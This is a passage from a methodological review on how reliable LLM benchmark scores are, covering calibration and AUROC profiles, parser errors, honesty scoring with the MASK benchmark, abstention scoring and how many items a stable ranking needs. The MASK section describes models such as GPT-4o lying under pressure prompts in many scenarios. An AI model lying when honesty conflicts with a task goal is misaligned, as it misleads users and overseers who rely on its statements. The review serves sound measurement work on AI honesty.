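The order is less certain if individual subjects are treated as random. The seven applied subjects with enough errors to analyse did not rank significantly higher than the science and formal subjects. The groups also don't seem to be natural units. Across models, the average correlation between AUROCs in two subjects was 0.173, whether or not the subjects were in the same group. A G-study of MMLU might therefore do better to use the 57 subjects as domains instead of six broad groups.

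Individual profiles were far less repeatable than the average order. Cacioli split the items randomly into halves and correlated each model's six AUROC values between them. The median correlation was 0.157, or 0.27 for the full test after applying the Spearman-Brown formula. Part of this correlation may come from the order that models share. By contrast, the ranking of models by overall AUROC was fairly repeatable.

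Each half had about 125 items per group, so the Spearman-Brown formula can predict how many items a profile reliability of 0.80 would take:

$$k = \frac{0.80 \times (1 - 0.157)}{0.157 \times (1 - 0.80)} \approx 21.5 \qquad\qquad 21.5 \times 125 \approx 2{,}700$$

The projected requirement is 2,700 items per group, or about 16,000 in total. MMLU is too small for this, because three of the six groups have fewer than 2,000 questions, including humanities, which has only 987. The projection assumes that the extra items resemble the existing ones and that errors shrink with test length in the usual way. The correlation it starts from is also imprecise. A second calculation, over 100 splits, gave a typical correlation of 0.076, which would imply about 6,100 items per group.

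Profiles are so unreliable mainly because the models made too few errors. Half of the 198 combinations of model and subject group had 20 or fewer wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.6 made eight errors on the 250 humanities questions, and the 95% interval for its AUROC there runs from 0.42 to 0.94.

Narrow intervals can also be misleading when they are based on few errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUROC varied the most between subjects, with 0.89 on applied questions and 0.49 on science. The science interval runs only from 0.47 to 0.50, but it comes from resampling seven wrong answers. If the model gave all seven its highest confidence, which would produce an AUROC just below 0.5, then every resample would contain only highest-confidence errors. But a model that expressed doubt in a third of its science errors could still plausibly make seven without expressing doubt, and its true AUROC could be about 0.65.

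Cacioli retested GLM-5 three months later, and its six AUROC values correlated at 0.75 on the 598 questions common to both runs. The typical correlation between different sets of questions is much lower, at 0.157. Although this is only one model, the difference shows how much a profile can depend on the particular items. Profiles were also more alike among models from the same developer, with a mean correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.09 between developers. Related models may share strengths in certain subjects, or they may get the same questions wrong, since they all answered the same set.

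The published AUROC values allow a rough G-study. Applying the mean-square method to all 198 values gives a model variance component of about 0.005 and a residual of about 0.0046, which combines the model-by-domain interaction with noise. The published intervals imply that the choice of items could account for roughly 0.004 of that residual, so the interaction may be close to zero, although noise could be hiding a moderate one. Several weak Gemma models with AUROC near 0.5 increase the model component. But within MMLU, with one prompt and one response format, models differ more clearly in their overall AUROC than in how their AUROC varies across domains.

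### Confidence values that no model gave

In the first version of the Atlas, GPT-oss-120B's confidence varied more than any other model's, but its AUROC was only 0.530. Cacioli later found that the software that read the responses had filled in 50 for 980 of the model's 1,500 confidence values because it found no number. With those values removed, the model's AUROC was 0.800, among the highest in the study. Cacioli also withdrew a conclusion about the relative importance of training method and model size that had relied on the false values.

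The same mistake would seriously distort a calibration score. A confidence of 0.5 has a squared difference of 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong, so 980 of 1,500 confidences filled in as 0.5 would add 0.163 to the Brier score. A model whose real confidences gave a Brier score of 0.08 would appear to score 0.19. If those real confidences were perfectly calibrated and 90% of the model's answers were right, it would also appear underconfident by about 0.26. Split-half reliability would not reveal the mistake, because the parsing error affects both halves.

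Cacioli could identify the false values because GPT-oss-120B never gave a confidence of 50 itself. Removing them doesn't fully solve the problem, because the share of missing confidences ranged from 59% in natural science to 74% in factual recall, and the 518 remaining responses are therefore not a random sample of the test. A benchmark should report how many values its parser filled in for each model, leave them out of the score, and publish the raw responses so that others can check.

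A similar problem affected *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, an earlier test by Cacioli. DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer 71 of its 72 free-text questions. The software recorded nearly all of these refusals as answers that R1 had kept and bet on, then marked them wrong. This made R1 look most confident when it was wrong, with a correlation of −0.80 between keeping an answer and being right. After *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) corrected the analysis and dropped the free-text questions, the correlation was 0.03. The battery's split-half correlation of 0.51, mentioned earlier, predates this correction, and one of the two halves included the faulty questions.

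### From one benchmark to another

The corrected battery has 452 two-option items that cover learning made-up words, judging factual claims, social reasoning, attention, and comparing quantities, such as whether 0.000999 or 0.00100 is larger. After each answer, the model chooses whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet that it is right, instead of stating a numerical confidence.

Twenty models took both the battery and the MMLU test in the Atlas, and the rank correlation between their AUROC values on the two was 0.00. The values should correlate if some models are generally better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The same 20 models also answered a second sample of 500 MMLU questions in the Atlas format, only 71 of which were in the first sample. AUROC on the two MMLU samples correlated at 0.88, so noise in the MMLU scores can't explain the lack of correlation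 with the battery.

Noise in the battery scores could explain part of the low correlation with MMLU. Half of the models made fewer than 35 errors on the battery, and DeepSeek-R1 made six. If the battery's AUROC had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.5 with MMLU would appear as 0.35 at most. With 20 models, the 95% interval around a correlation of zero runs from about −0.45 to 0.45, so the result rules out a strong relationship but not a moderate one.

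*The Metacognitive Probe* combined five confidence tasks into one score, which also showed no clear correlation with outside measures. But the study tested only eight models, so a correlation had to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant. Four of the five tasks also did not meet the study's own standard for reliability.

A model's tendency to say it can answer an item does carry over, to some extent, from one type of question to another. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting asked 20 models yes-or-no questions about whether they could answer an item, for example without a passage that contained the relevant facts. Some models said yes much more often than others, and the Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. The share of yes answers under one type of question correlated with the share under another at about 0.5. Three of the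 five types were about mathematics problems and two were about reading-comprehension items. Four of the ten possible pairs therefore compare types from the same benchmark, so 0.5 may overstate how well the tendency carries over to a new one.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different properties. Suppose a model gets 80% of items right on each of two benchmarks and says yes to 90% of the items on both. On the first benchmark, it says no only to items it gets wrong, which covers half of its wrong answers and gives an AUROC of 0.75. On the second, it says no at the same rate for right and wrong answers, so its AUROC is 0.5. The model says yes equally often on both benchmarks and has the same overconfidence gap of 0.10, but on the second, its yes answers don't help identify mistakes.

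Even if a model's tendency to be confident is stable, its calibration may not be, because calibration scores also depend on accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini's confidences clustered around values such as 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 before they trained it. One would expect its large differences in ECE if its confidence changes less than its accuracy.

### No general trait, or two response formats

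One explanation for the zero correlation is that models have no general ability to recognise their own mistakes. A model might do it well for medical facts and badly for social reasoning. The other explanation is that models have this general ability, but choosing to keep or withdraw an answer measures it differently from giving a confidence rating between 0 and 100. The battery and MMLU differ in both subject matter and response format, so comparing them can't distinguish between these explanations.

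The battery's results seem to favour the first explanation. For each task, Cacioli calculated how much more often a model withdrew wrong answers than right ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was 8 percentage points on the word-learning task and 93 on the comparisons of quantity, although the format was the same. But the model made only two errors on the 88 comparisons and withdrew both. For GLM-5, the difference on social reasoning was 59 points, based on five errors, of which it withdrew three. These are far too few errors to show that the ability varies between tasks.

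Training experiments give better evidence. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten open models to predict their chance of getting a multiple-choice question right before answering it, then tested them on topics left out of the training. In arithmetic, where the new topics were similar to the old ones, the correlation between one model's predictions and its actual chance of being right was 0.99. In medicine, where the topics were further apart, the correlation was 0.81. The medical predictions correlated more closely, at 0.94, with the model's consistency, meaning how strongly it favoured one option, right or wrong.

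The models learned to track consistency early in training, and this carried over to other datasets. They learned to track accuracy later, and this stayed close to the training topics. Tracking consistency can still give different calibration in different subjects. It works well where a model's consistent answers are usually right, and badly where the model keeps choosing the same wrong option.

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether the effects of confidence training transfer between subjects and between formats. They trained GPT-4.1-mini either to give a numerical confidence or to pick which of two questions it was more likely to get right. Training on numerical confidence with general knowledge, mathematics and trivia raised the AUROC of numerical confidence by an average of 0.05 in three new areas, including medicine and law. Training on comparisons between questions did not improve the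 AUROC of numerical confidence, which changed by −0.02 on average. Llama-3.1-70B also showed little transfer between formats.

The way a model is asked for its confidence can also alter results when the questions stay the same. When Kale asked for confidence before the models answered, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a better ECE than GPT-5.4 on logic, 0.341 against 0.483. The order reversed when the request came after the answer. Cacioli reanalysed another team's data on 11 models, ten benchmarks and 17 ways of asking for confidence, using a check for confidence values that fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With a cut-off of 0.9, the check rejected 19% of the combinations of model and benchmark under one way of asking and 60% under another.

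Some of the battery's most extreme results also look like reactions to the format. DeepSeek-R1 got 99% of the items right but withdrew 95% of its correct answers. Yet its numerical confidence on MMLU separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.769. By contrast, three Gemma 3 models' choices to keep or withdraw answers carried some information about correctness, but the AUROC of their numerical confidence on MMLU was between 0.50 and 0.57.

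The same format can measure different things in different subjects. When Moran and Whiting asked models whether they could solve a mathematics problem, models trained to reason step by step often solved it first and reported the result. On factual questions, a yes was closer to a guess about difficulty. A difference between the two subjects may therefore reflect how a model produced its confidence, as well as how well it predicts which questions it can answer.

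The evidence favors the format explanation but doesn't rule out real differences between subjects. A direct test would use both formats on both sets of items, which would take about 39,000 new responses for the 20 models already tested on both. If the models ranked differently under the two formats on the same items, format would explain at least part of the missing correlation. If they ranked differently on the two sets of items under the same format, and both sets contained enough errors, the ability would depend on the subject or task.

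## Honesty scores: scenarios, beliefs and judges

A calibration score compares a model's confidence with whether its answers are right, while an honesty score compares what the model asserts with what it otherwise treats as true. A model that states its own false belief is inaccurate but honest. If a model gives the correct poverty rate when asked directly but a different one when drafting a campaign leaflet, it is dishonest, even if it is well calibrated on ordinary questions.

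An honesty score needs at least two responses to each item, one under pressure and one without it, and a human or automated judge must decide whether they conflict. Each step can add error.

### How MASK labels a response

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty with 1,500 scenarios, 1,000 of them public. Each scenario has a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The model first receives a pressure prompt, which sets a realistic task where telling the truth conflicts with another goal. It then answers a neutral question about the proposition three times. If the proposition has only two possible values, the model also answers two indirect questions.

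A judge model reads each response and decides which value of the proposition, if any, the response asserts. A program then compares the value asserted under pressure with the model's belief, which is taken from its neutral answers. The response is a lie if the two contradict each other and honest if they match. It is classed as evasion if the model avoids a clear statement, and as no belief if the neutral answers are inconsistent or show that the model doesn't know.

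The honesty score is 1 minus the share of all scenarios in which the model lies, so evasions and missing beliefs count the same as honest answers. The last column below leaves them out.

| Model | Honest | Lie | Neither | Honesty score | Honest share of clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 73.4% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 55.5% | 33% |
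| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 86.9% | 51% |

Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, has the best honesty score in the study, mostly because it rarely produces both a clear belief and a clear statement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet does better than Llama in the cases where both are clear. Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power had worse honesty scores, but the relationship weakened when they left out scenarios where the model had no belief.

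Other studies score honesty differently. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) averages only over "well-defined" examples and reports 69% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a MASK score of 53.6% for Llama 3.3 70B and describes it as the fraction of honest answers. This score is close to the 55.1% implied by the original lie rate, but more than twice the 24.7% of responses that Ren and colleagues labelled honest. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) replaced MASK's judge, GPT-4o, with the cheaper GPT-5-mini. Published honesty scores are therefore hard to compare without knowing which examples were excluded and which judge was used.

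### The facets of an honesty score

| Facet | How MASK samples it | What reduces its error |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 1,500 scenarios | More scenarios |
| Type of pressure | Six types | More types, unless the claim covers only these six |
| Belief question | Three repeats, sometimes two indirect questions | Questions with different wordings |
| Run | One response to each pressure prompt | More scenarios or more runs |
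| Judge | One model | More judges, or labels from people |

In MASK, people wrote each pressure prompt separately, so the effects of the prompts' wording largely average out over scenarios, unlike in calibration tests that use the same request for confidence on every item. Many scenarios share the judge's instructions, however, so any error those instructions cause does not average out.

Ren and colleagues did not test equivalent rewordings of the pressure prompts, so the size of this component is unknown. They found that adding an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score by 12.2 points for Llama 2 7B and 8.8 points for Llama 2 13B. But this instruction changes what the model is asked to do, so adding it creates a different test.

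The six types of pressure cover known facts, facts supplied in the prompt, repeating an earlier falsehood, inventing statistics, continuing a false draft and writing disinformation. The mix of types can affect how much improvement a benchmark shows. In the activation-steering study, changing Llama 3.3 70B's internal activity to make it more honest raised its score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, depending on the method. The gains were largest on known and supplied facts and smaller on types such as statistics, so a benchmark with more statistics scenarios would have shown less improvement.

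Scores also depend on how many times each prompt runs. GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of scenarios when each pressure prompt ran once, and at least once in 63.0% of scenarios when each ran ten times. It must lie nearly always in some scenarios and almost never in others, because if every scenario had the same 44.5% chance of producing a lie, ten runs would produce at least one in 99.7% of scenarios. If these chances vary between scenarios according to a beta distribution, a common model for such probabilities, variation between runs of the same scenario makes up about 27% of the variance of a single label.

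The gap between two models can depend on which measure is used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5 1.5B had almost the same lie rate in one run (26.6% and 26.9%), but over ten runs their rates were 42.1% and 57.7%. The ten-run measure is useful for catching occasional lies, but it also gives the judge ten chances to flag an honest model.

### How a judge distorts a low lie rate

A judge can miss lies and can flag honest responses. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of lies it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest responses it flags. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this relationship between the true rate and the flagged rate:

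$$\text{flagged rate} = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \times \text{true rate}$$

Suppose a model lies in 2% of 1,000 scenarios, and the judge catches 90% of lies but flags 5% of honest responses:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Honest responses | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The measured lie rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%, and 49 of the 67 flagged responses are honest. If the developer halved the true rate to 1%, the measured rate would fall only to about 5.9%. Adding scenarios would make the measured rate more precise but no closer to the true rate. The same judge's errors distort the measured rate much less when lies are common. For example, a true rate of 45% would be measured as about 43%.

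If the judge has the same error rates for every model, the measured differences between models shrink but their order stays the same. The order can reverse when the error rates differ between models. Suppose the judge flags only 2% of a second model's honest responses, perhaps because that model writes more plainly. If the second model lies in 4% of scenarios, its measured rate is about 5.5%. It would appear more honest than the first model, although it lies twice as often.

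An analyst can correct the measured rate by subtracting the judge's false-positive rate and dividing by the difference between its true-positive and false-positive rates. In the example, (0.067 − 0.05)/0.85 gives back 0.02. But people have to label some responses to estimate the judge's error rates. With 200 hand-labelled honest responses, uncertainty about the false-positive rate alone gives the corrected lie rate a margin of about 3.5 percentage points, which is larger than the 2% rate being measured. Reducing this margin to one point takes about 2,400 labels.

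Feng and colleagues account for this uncertainty in a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. With 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, their test did clearly worse than it would have if the judge's error rates were known exactly. They also show that if the judge is poor enough, it is better to use only the human labels.

The 5% false-positive rate can include errors about beliefs as well as misread statements. For example, the judge might misread 3% of honest statements, and the belief question might give the wrong belief for another 2%. Asking the belief question three times helps if its errors are random. If each neutral answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong about a yes-or-no belief, all three are wrong in only 1 in 1,000 scenarios, although MASK would exclude 27% of scenarios because the answers disagree. Repetition does not help if the question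 is misleading and produces the same wrong answer each time, so indirect questions are a better check for that kind of error.

Ren and colleagues checked the whole process by hand on 150 cases and got the same result in 86.4% of them. With so few cases, the true agreement could plausibly be from 80% to 91%. The figure also doesn't show how many disagreements were cases wrongly labelled as lies, so nobody could use it to correct a lie rate.

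Some disagreement comes from the definition of a lie. MASK counts a response as a lie only if it contradicts one proposition, such as that a church's staff know about rodents in the building, so a response can mislead in another way and still count as honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found low agreement between MASK's labels and those of a judge that read the full exchange. The judge often found lies in responses that MASK had labelled honest, and when the researchers read the responses, they frequently agreed with the judge. They consider this less serious when MASK is used to compare models' general tendency to lie, which is reasonable if the errors affect the models about equally.

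Judges, like prompts, can be treated as fixed or random, and *How many prompts, models, and runs?* allows either choice when models give the ratings. A fixed judge is suitable for a claim about lies as GPT-4o labels them, but a claim about lies in general needs several judges, especially since disagreement between judges about particular responses was the largest source of variance in Messing's safety test.

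The judge's prompt also needs checking. Choi, Park and colleagues (*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, 2026) do this by adding typos, inserting line breaks and replacing some words with synonyms. They compare a judge with people only after it passes this check, because a judge can be stable under these changes and still disagree with human readers.

### How many scenarios a lie rate needs

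If the labels are correct and the scenarios are independent, the earlier formula for the number of items also works for a lie rate $r$, with $s^2 = r(1-r)$.

Measuring a lie rate of 30% with a margin of 5 points takes about 320 scenarios, and a margin of 2 points takes about 2,000. With MASK's 1,500 scenarios, GPT-4o's rate of 44.5% has a margin of 2.5 points, so the rates for GPT-4.5 (43.5%) and DeepSeek-R1 (42.9%) fall inside its interval. If the scenarios were divided evenly among the six types of pressure, the margin for each type would be about 6 points.

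This formula fails when a test finds no lies, because it gives a margin of zero. If the true rate of lying is $r$, the chance of seeing no lies in $n$ independent scenarios is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $r$ gives an upper 95% bound of about $3/n$. With no lies in 300 scenarios, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 scenarios with no lies.

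A judge that catches only 90% of lies raises the bound to about $3/(0.9n)$. If the judge also flags 5% of honest responses, a test of 300 scenarios will produce about 15 flags even if the model never lies, so people have to review the flagged responses before using the bound. Repeated runs don't count as extra scenarios. If the model behaves the same way every time, running 30 scenarios ten times each without a lie gives a bound of about 10% for new scenarios, not the 1% that 300 different scenarios would give.

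Scenarios written from the same template also provide less information than independent ones. Suppose a developer writes 32 templates, such as a salesperson hiding a product's defect, and makes ten versions of each by changing the product and the names. If a model lies to protect one product, it will probably lie to protect another. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 320 scenarios then give about as much precision as 58 independent ones, and the margin of error around a 30% lie rate grows from 5 percentage points to 12.

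Shared templates can have a worse effect on a zero count. If all versions of a template produce the same behaviour, 300 scenarios from ten templates provide only ten independent observations, and finding no lies would be compatible with a lie rate of up to 26%. MASK uses pressure prompts written by people because automatically generated ones were poor and too similar.

### A score that credits abstention

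Another kind of score tests whether a model admits it doesn't know something. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is a set of factual questions from six fields, including law and health. A model gets 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a partly correct answer or for declining to answer. The index is the average of these points multiplied by 100, so it runs from −100 to 100.

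If a model's answer is right with probability $p$ and otherwise wrong, answering earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ points on average. The model should therefore answer when $p$ is above 0.5 and decline otherwise. The index rewards a model for recognising which side of this threshold it is on, but also for knowing more. It can't distinguish a lie from a mistake because it doesn't compare answers with separately measured beliefs.

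The original version had 6,000 questions. The current one, version 1.1, has 3,000 and runs each question once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy, so most models' scores fell even though the models hadn't changed.

The variance of one question's points is the share of correct answers plus the share of wrong ones, minus the square of the average. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68% and an index of 46, which implies that it answers 22% of the questions wrong. With 3,000 independent questions, the index has a margin of about 3 points. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48, which is within that margin of Fable's score, and Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54.

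Jackson and colleagues justified using a single run by repeating the original test ten times for some models, which gave standard deviations below 0.005. This figure is presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, because changing one answer would move a score by more than 0.005 on a scale from −100 to 100. It equals half a point on the larger scale. The choice of questions adds more uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.1, which led the original ranking with an index of 4.8 and an accuracy of 36%, the standard error with 6,000 questions is about 1.1 points.

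Scores on the public and private questions in version 1.1 correlate at 0.991 across 86 models, although a high correlation is easy to get when models differ so widely.

A model that declines every question gets an index of 0. That score would have ranked fourth of 36 models in the original test, although the model would be useless. It would also get 0 on every new set of questions, so its score would be perfectly repeatable.

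### Consistency and validity

Internal consistency shows that the items in a test tend to rank models in the same way, but not what the items measure. Suppose ten models each stand by a fixed share of their answers, whether the answers are right or wrong, and that share ranges from 50% to 100% across the models. The share of wrong answers that each model stands by would correlate almost perfectly between two halves of a large test. But a user would learn nothing about whether an answer was right from a model's decision to stand by it.

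Personality questionnaires have the same problem with people who answer "true" to everything, so they include checks for such habits. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts these checks for language models that choose whether to keep or withdraw each answer. One index, L, is the share of wrong answers that the model keeps. Another, Fp, is the share of right answers that it withdraws. A third is the withdrawal rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones, which should be negative. A model that keeps 97% of its right answers and 97% of its wrong ones has an L of 0.97, an Fp of 0.03 and a third index of zero.

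In November 2026 Cacioli withdrew the first results because of the scoring errors described in the previous section. In those results, four of 20 models were invalid and L had an internal consistency of 0.92, out of a maximum of 1. In the corrected analysis, only DeepSeek-R1 is invalid, because of its high Fp, while four models are indeterminate and 15 are valid. The internal consistency of L fell to 0.64, so the original value was high despite the scoring errors and may have been partly due to them.

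The correction also changed what "valid" means. Under an earlier rule, a simulated model that kept a random 80% of its answers passed about half the time, because its behavior was not extreme. A model now passes only if it withdraws wrong answers significantly more often than right ones. Cacioli chose the new rules using the same data, so they still need to be tested on new models.

These checks need many wrong answers. Showing that a model keeps nearly everything takes at least 35 errors if it keeps every one, and 139 if it keeps 95%. At the typical accuracy of 92%, that means about 440 to 1,740 items. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers, which suggests that it keeps nearly everything, but 24 errors are too few to establish this. When Cacioli repeatedly drew random halves of the 452 items, only six of the 20 verdicts stayed the same at least 90% of the time.

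A consistent questionnaire can fail to predict behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave 25 models 300 items about their own tendencies, 30 times each. The resulting five scales, which included caution and verbosity, had internal consistencies of at least 0.93, and scores from different runs correlated at 0.965 or higher. But models' descriptions of themselves correlated with people's ratings of their responses at only 0.09 on average. Direct questions and short scenarios about the same tendencies also ranked the models in unrelated orders.

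Agreement with a language-model judge isn't conclusive either. On the responsiveness scale, models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings of the same behaviour. None of the five scales measured honesty, but the results are a reason to check honesty scores against human ratings.

MASK avoids part of this problem because it measures what a model does under pressure instead of asking whether it is honest. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, and its replies matched MASK's labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. This agreement is some evidence for the labels, but it relies on self-report.

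There is less evidence that MASK predicts behaviour elsewhere. *Lies We Can See* (2026) reran MASK's public scenarios on 12 models and compared the scores with how often each model won a game as a secret impostor. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty but won about as often as the average model, and the paper does not claim that MASK predicts success in the game. With 12 models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant. Winning also depends on skill at deception, while MASK measures how readily a model lies, so even a clear lack of correlation would be weak evidence against MASK.

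## How many items a dependable ranking needs

The D-study below compares several plans for the invented Brier-score example. It leaves out the domain term, so it applies to a benchmark with a fixed mix of subjects.

### Five plans compared

With 200 items, five wordings and one run of each combination, the relative error variance is:

$$\frac{0.03}{200} + \frac{0.0002}{5} + \frac{0.01}{1{,}000} + \frac{0.02}{1{,}000} = 0.00022$$

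The real differences between models have a variance of 0.0009, so $G$ is 0.0009/0.00112, or about 0.80. The table gives $G$ for other plans, along with $\Phi$, the coefficient for claims about a model's level.

| Items | Wordings | Responses per model | $G$ | $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| 200 | 5, each on every item | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
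| 1,000 | 5, each on 200 items | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 5, each on every item | 5,000 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Three of the plans use 1,000 responses per model. Writing four more wordings of 200 existing items gives about the same $G$ as writing 800 new items and is much less work. If the 1,000 items already exist, the best of the three plans is to divide them among the five wordings. This plan does nearly as well as the last plan using a fifth of the responses, provided every model gets the same wording of each item.

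The next table gives the number of items needed for three values of $G$ under this divided design. Some of these values are out of reach because the number of wordings limits how high $G$ can go.

| Wordings | Items for 0.80 | Items for 0.90 | Items for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 2 | 480 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 5 | 320 | 1,000 | 8,100 |
| 10 | 290 | 750 | 2,200 |

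Whether to add items or wordings depends on the model-by-prompt component, which is the least certain number in the example. If it were 0.00002 instead of 0.0002, as the more reassuring evidence on rewording suggests, 1,000 items with one wording would give a $G$ of 0.92, and 200 items with five wordings would give 0.83. The pilot described earlier would help show which case applies.

### What 0.80 means for two models

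Suppose the models' true scores and the errors are both normally distributed, and someone picks two models at random. The true difference between them and the difference in the test then correlate at $\sqrt{G}$. The test puts the two models in the wrong order when these differences have opposite signs, which happens with probability:

$$\frac{\arccos\sqrt{G}}{\pi}$$

At a $G$ of 0.80, the chance of putting a pair of models in the wrong order is 15%, or about one in seven. A list of 15 models has 105 pairs, so about 15 pairs would be in the wrong order. The chance is 20% at a $G$ of 0.64, 10% at 0.90 and 7% at 0.95. Two tests that each have a $G$ of 0.80 would order about 20% of pairs differently, because both contain errors.

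These figures are averages over all pairs, and most of the mistakes involve models that are close together. With 200 items and five wordings, two models whose true Brier scores differ by 0.06 have about a 0.2% chance of appearing in the wrong order. But if 15 models have normally distributed scores with the example's standard deviation of 0.03, the average gap between neighbours is about 0.007. Two models that far apart would appear in the wrong order 36% of the time. With 1,000 items and five wordings, for which $G$ is 0.92, this would still happen 27% of the time.

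Reducing that to 5% would require a $G$ of about 0.99, which in the example means about 10,000 items divided among 50 wordings. Few benchmarks could be that large, so reporting groups of models is usually more sensible than reporting a strict order.

### Neighbours on real leaderboards

Leaderboards that measure accuracy have the same problem. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) shortened five benchmarks, which had between 1,267 and 14,042 items, to the half of each benchmark's items that least favoured particular families of models, such as Qwen or Llama, while keeping the mix of subjects and difficulty. The short and full versions ranked the models similarly, with rank correlations from 0.90 to 0.95. Only 2.5% to 4.2% of all pairs from different families changed order, but among pairs that had been within one percentage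 point of each other, 31% to 47% changed order.

Part of that came from how Zheng and Yang chose the items. When they drew equally short versions at random, 11% to 35% of the close pairs typically changed order. Those random halves share their items with the full benchmark, so a half-length test made of new questions would probably reverse more pairs.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) compares the top thirty entries on the programming benchmark SWE-bench and finds no significant difference within any of the 29 pairs of neighbouring entries. The test compared results task by task, which cancelled out the difficulty that both entries in a pair shared. Of all 435 possible pairs, 194 differed significantly before correcting for the number of comparisons, and 41 did afterwards. The benchmark can therefore separate some strong entries from weaker ones, but it can't show which of two adjacent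 entries is better.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found slightly better separation on ten-model leaderboards where a language model judges the responses, with between four and six of the nine neighbouring pairs too close to call. For one judge on Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended requests, the choice of requests alone left six pairs unresolved, while variation between the judge's runs alone left three, so running that judge more often would not have settled the order.

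### Item counts from the Metacognitive Profile Atlas

The invented example shows how the calculation works, but working out how many items a ranking needs in practice requires real data. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* reports the best available figure for confidence scores, a split-half correlation of 0.868 for AUROC.

Each half had about 750 items, so the Spearman-Brown formula can be turned round to find the number of items for a target reliability $\rho^*$:

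$$n = 750 \times \frac{\rho^*\,(1 - 0.868)}{0.868\,(1 - \rho^*)}$$

This gives about 460 items for a reliability of 0.80, 1,030 for 0.90 and 2,170 for 0.95. Some models had incomplete runs, so the halves averaged closer to 700 items. Accounting for this would lower each figure by about 7%.

With only 33 models, the correlation's 95% interval runs from about 0.75 to 0.93, so a reliability of 0.90 could plausibly require anywhere from 490 to 2,300 items. The first version of the study reported a correlation of 0.893, which would have implied about 810 items. Removing false confidence values that the software had filled in lowered the correlation, so the ranking looked less reliable even though the data had improved.

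These counts cover little besides error from the choice of items, because every model was tested with one prompt at temperature zero. They also apply to AUROC rather than to a calibration score. For comparison, the invented Brier-score example, with its prompt fixed, would need about 220 items to reach 0.80 and 490 to reach 0.90.

The 460-item figure also needs caution because it is an extrapolation to a shorter test. Claude Opus 4.6 got 95% of the questions right, so it would make only about 23 errors on 460 items, too few to estimate AUROC precisely.

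### Closer models need more items

The Atlas gives a real example of how reliability depends on which models are compared. Its full test has a reliability of about 0.93. If the models' true AUROCs were spread half as widely, their variance would be a quarter as large. With the same measurement error, the reliability would fall to:

$$\frac{0.93/4}{0.93/4 + 0.07} \approx 0.77$$

To make up for this, the test would need four times as many items.

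| Target reliability | Items for the Atlas's models | Items if the spread were halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 460 | 1,820 |
| 0.90 | 1,030 | 4,110 |
| 0.95 | 2,170 | 8,670 |

The AUROCs of the Atlas's models vary widely, from 0.498 for Gemma 3 1B, which is chance level, to 0.806 for Claude Opus 4.6, with a standard deviation of 0.09. Leaving out the four Gemma 3 models cuts the standard deviation to 0.066. If the average error stayed the same, the reliability of the full test would then be about 0.87, and reaching 0.90 would take about 2,100 items instead of 1,030.

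Among the eight Anthropic models, the same calculation gives a reliability of only about 0.4, and most of that comes from Claude Opus 4.1, whose AUROC is 0.708. The other seven are between 0.767 and 0.806. The Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error between 0.020 and 0.031 for Claude Opus 4.6, so that range of 0.039 is at most two standard errors wide. Seven models with identical true AUROCs and independent errors would spread over about 2.7 standard errors on average. So 1,500 questions are easily enough to separate Claude Opus 4.6 from Gemma 3 1B, but they provide almost no information about the order of those seven.

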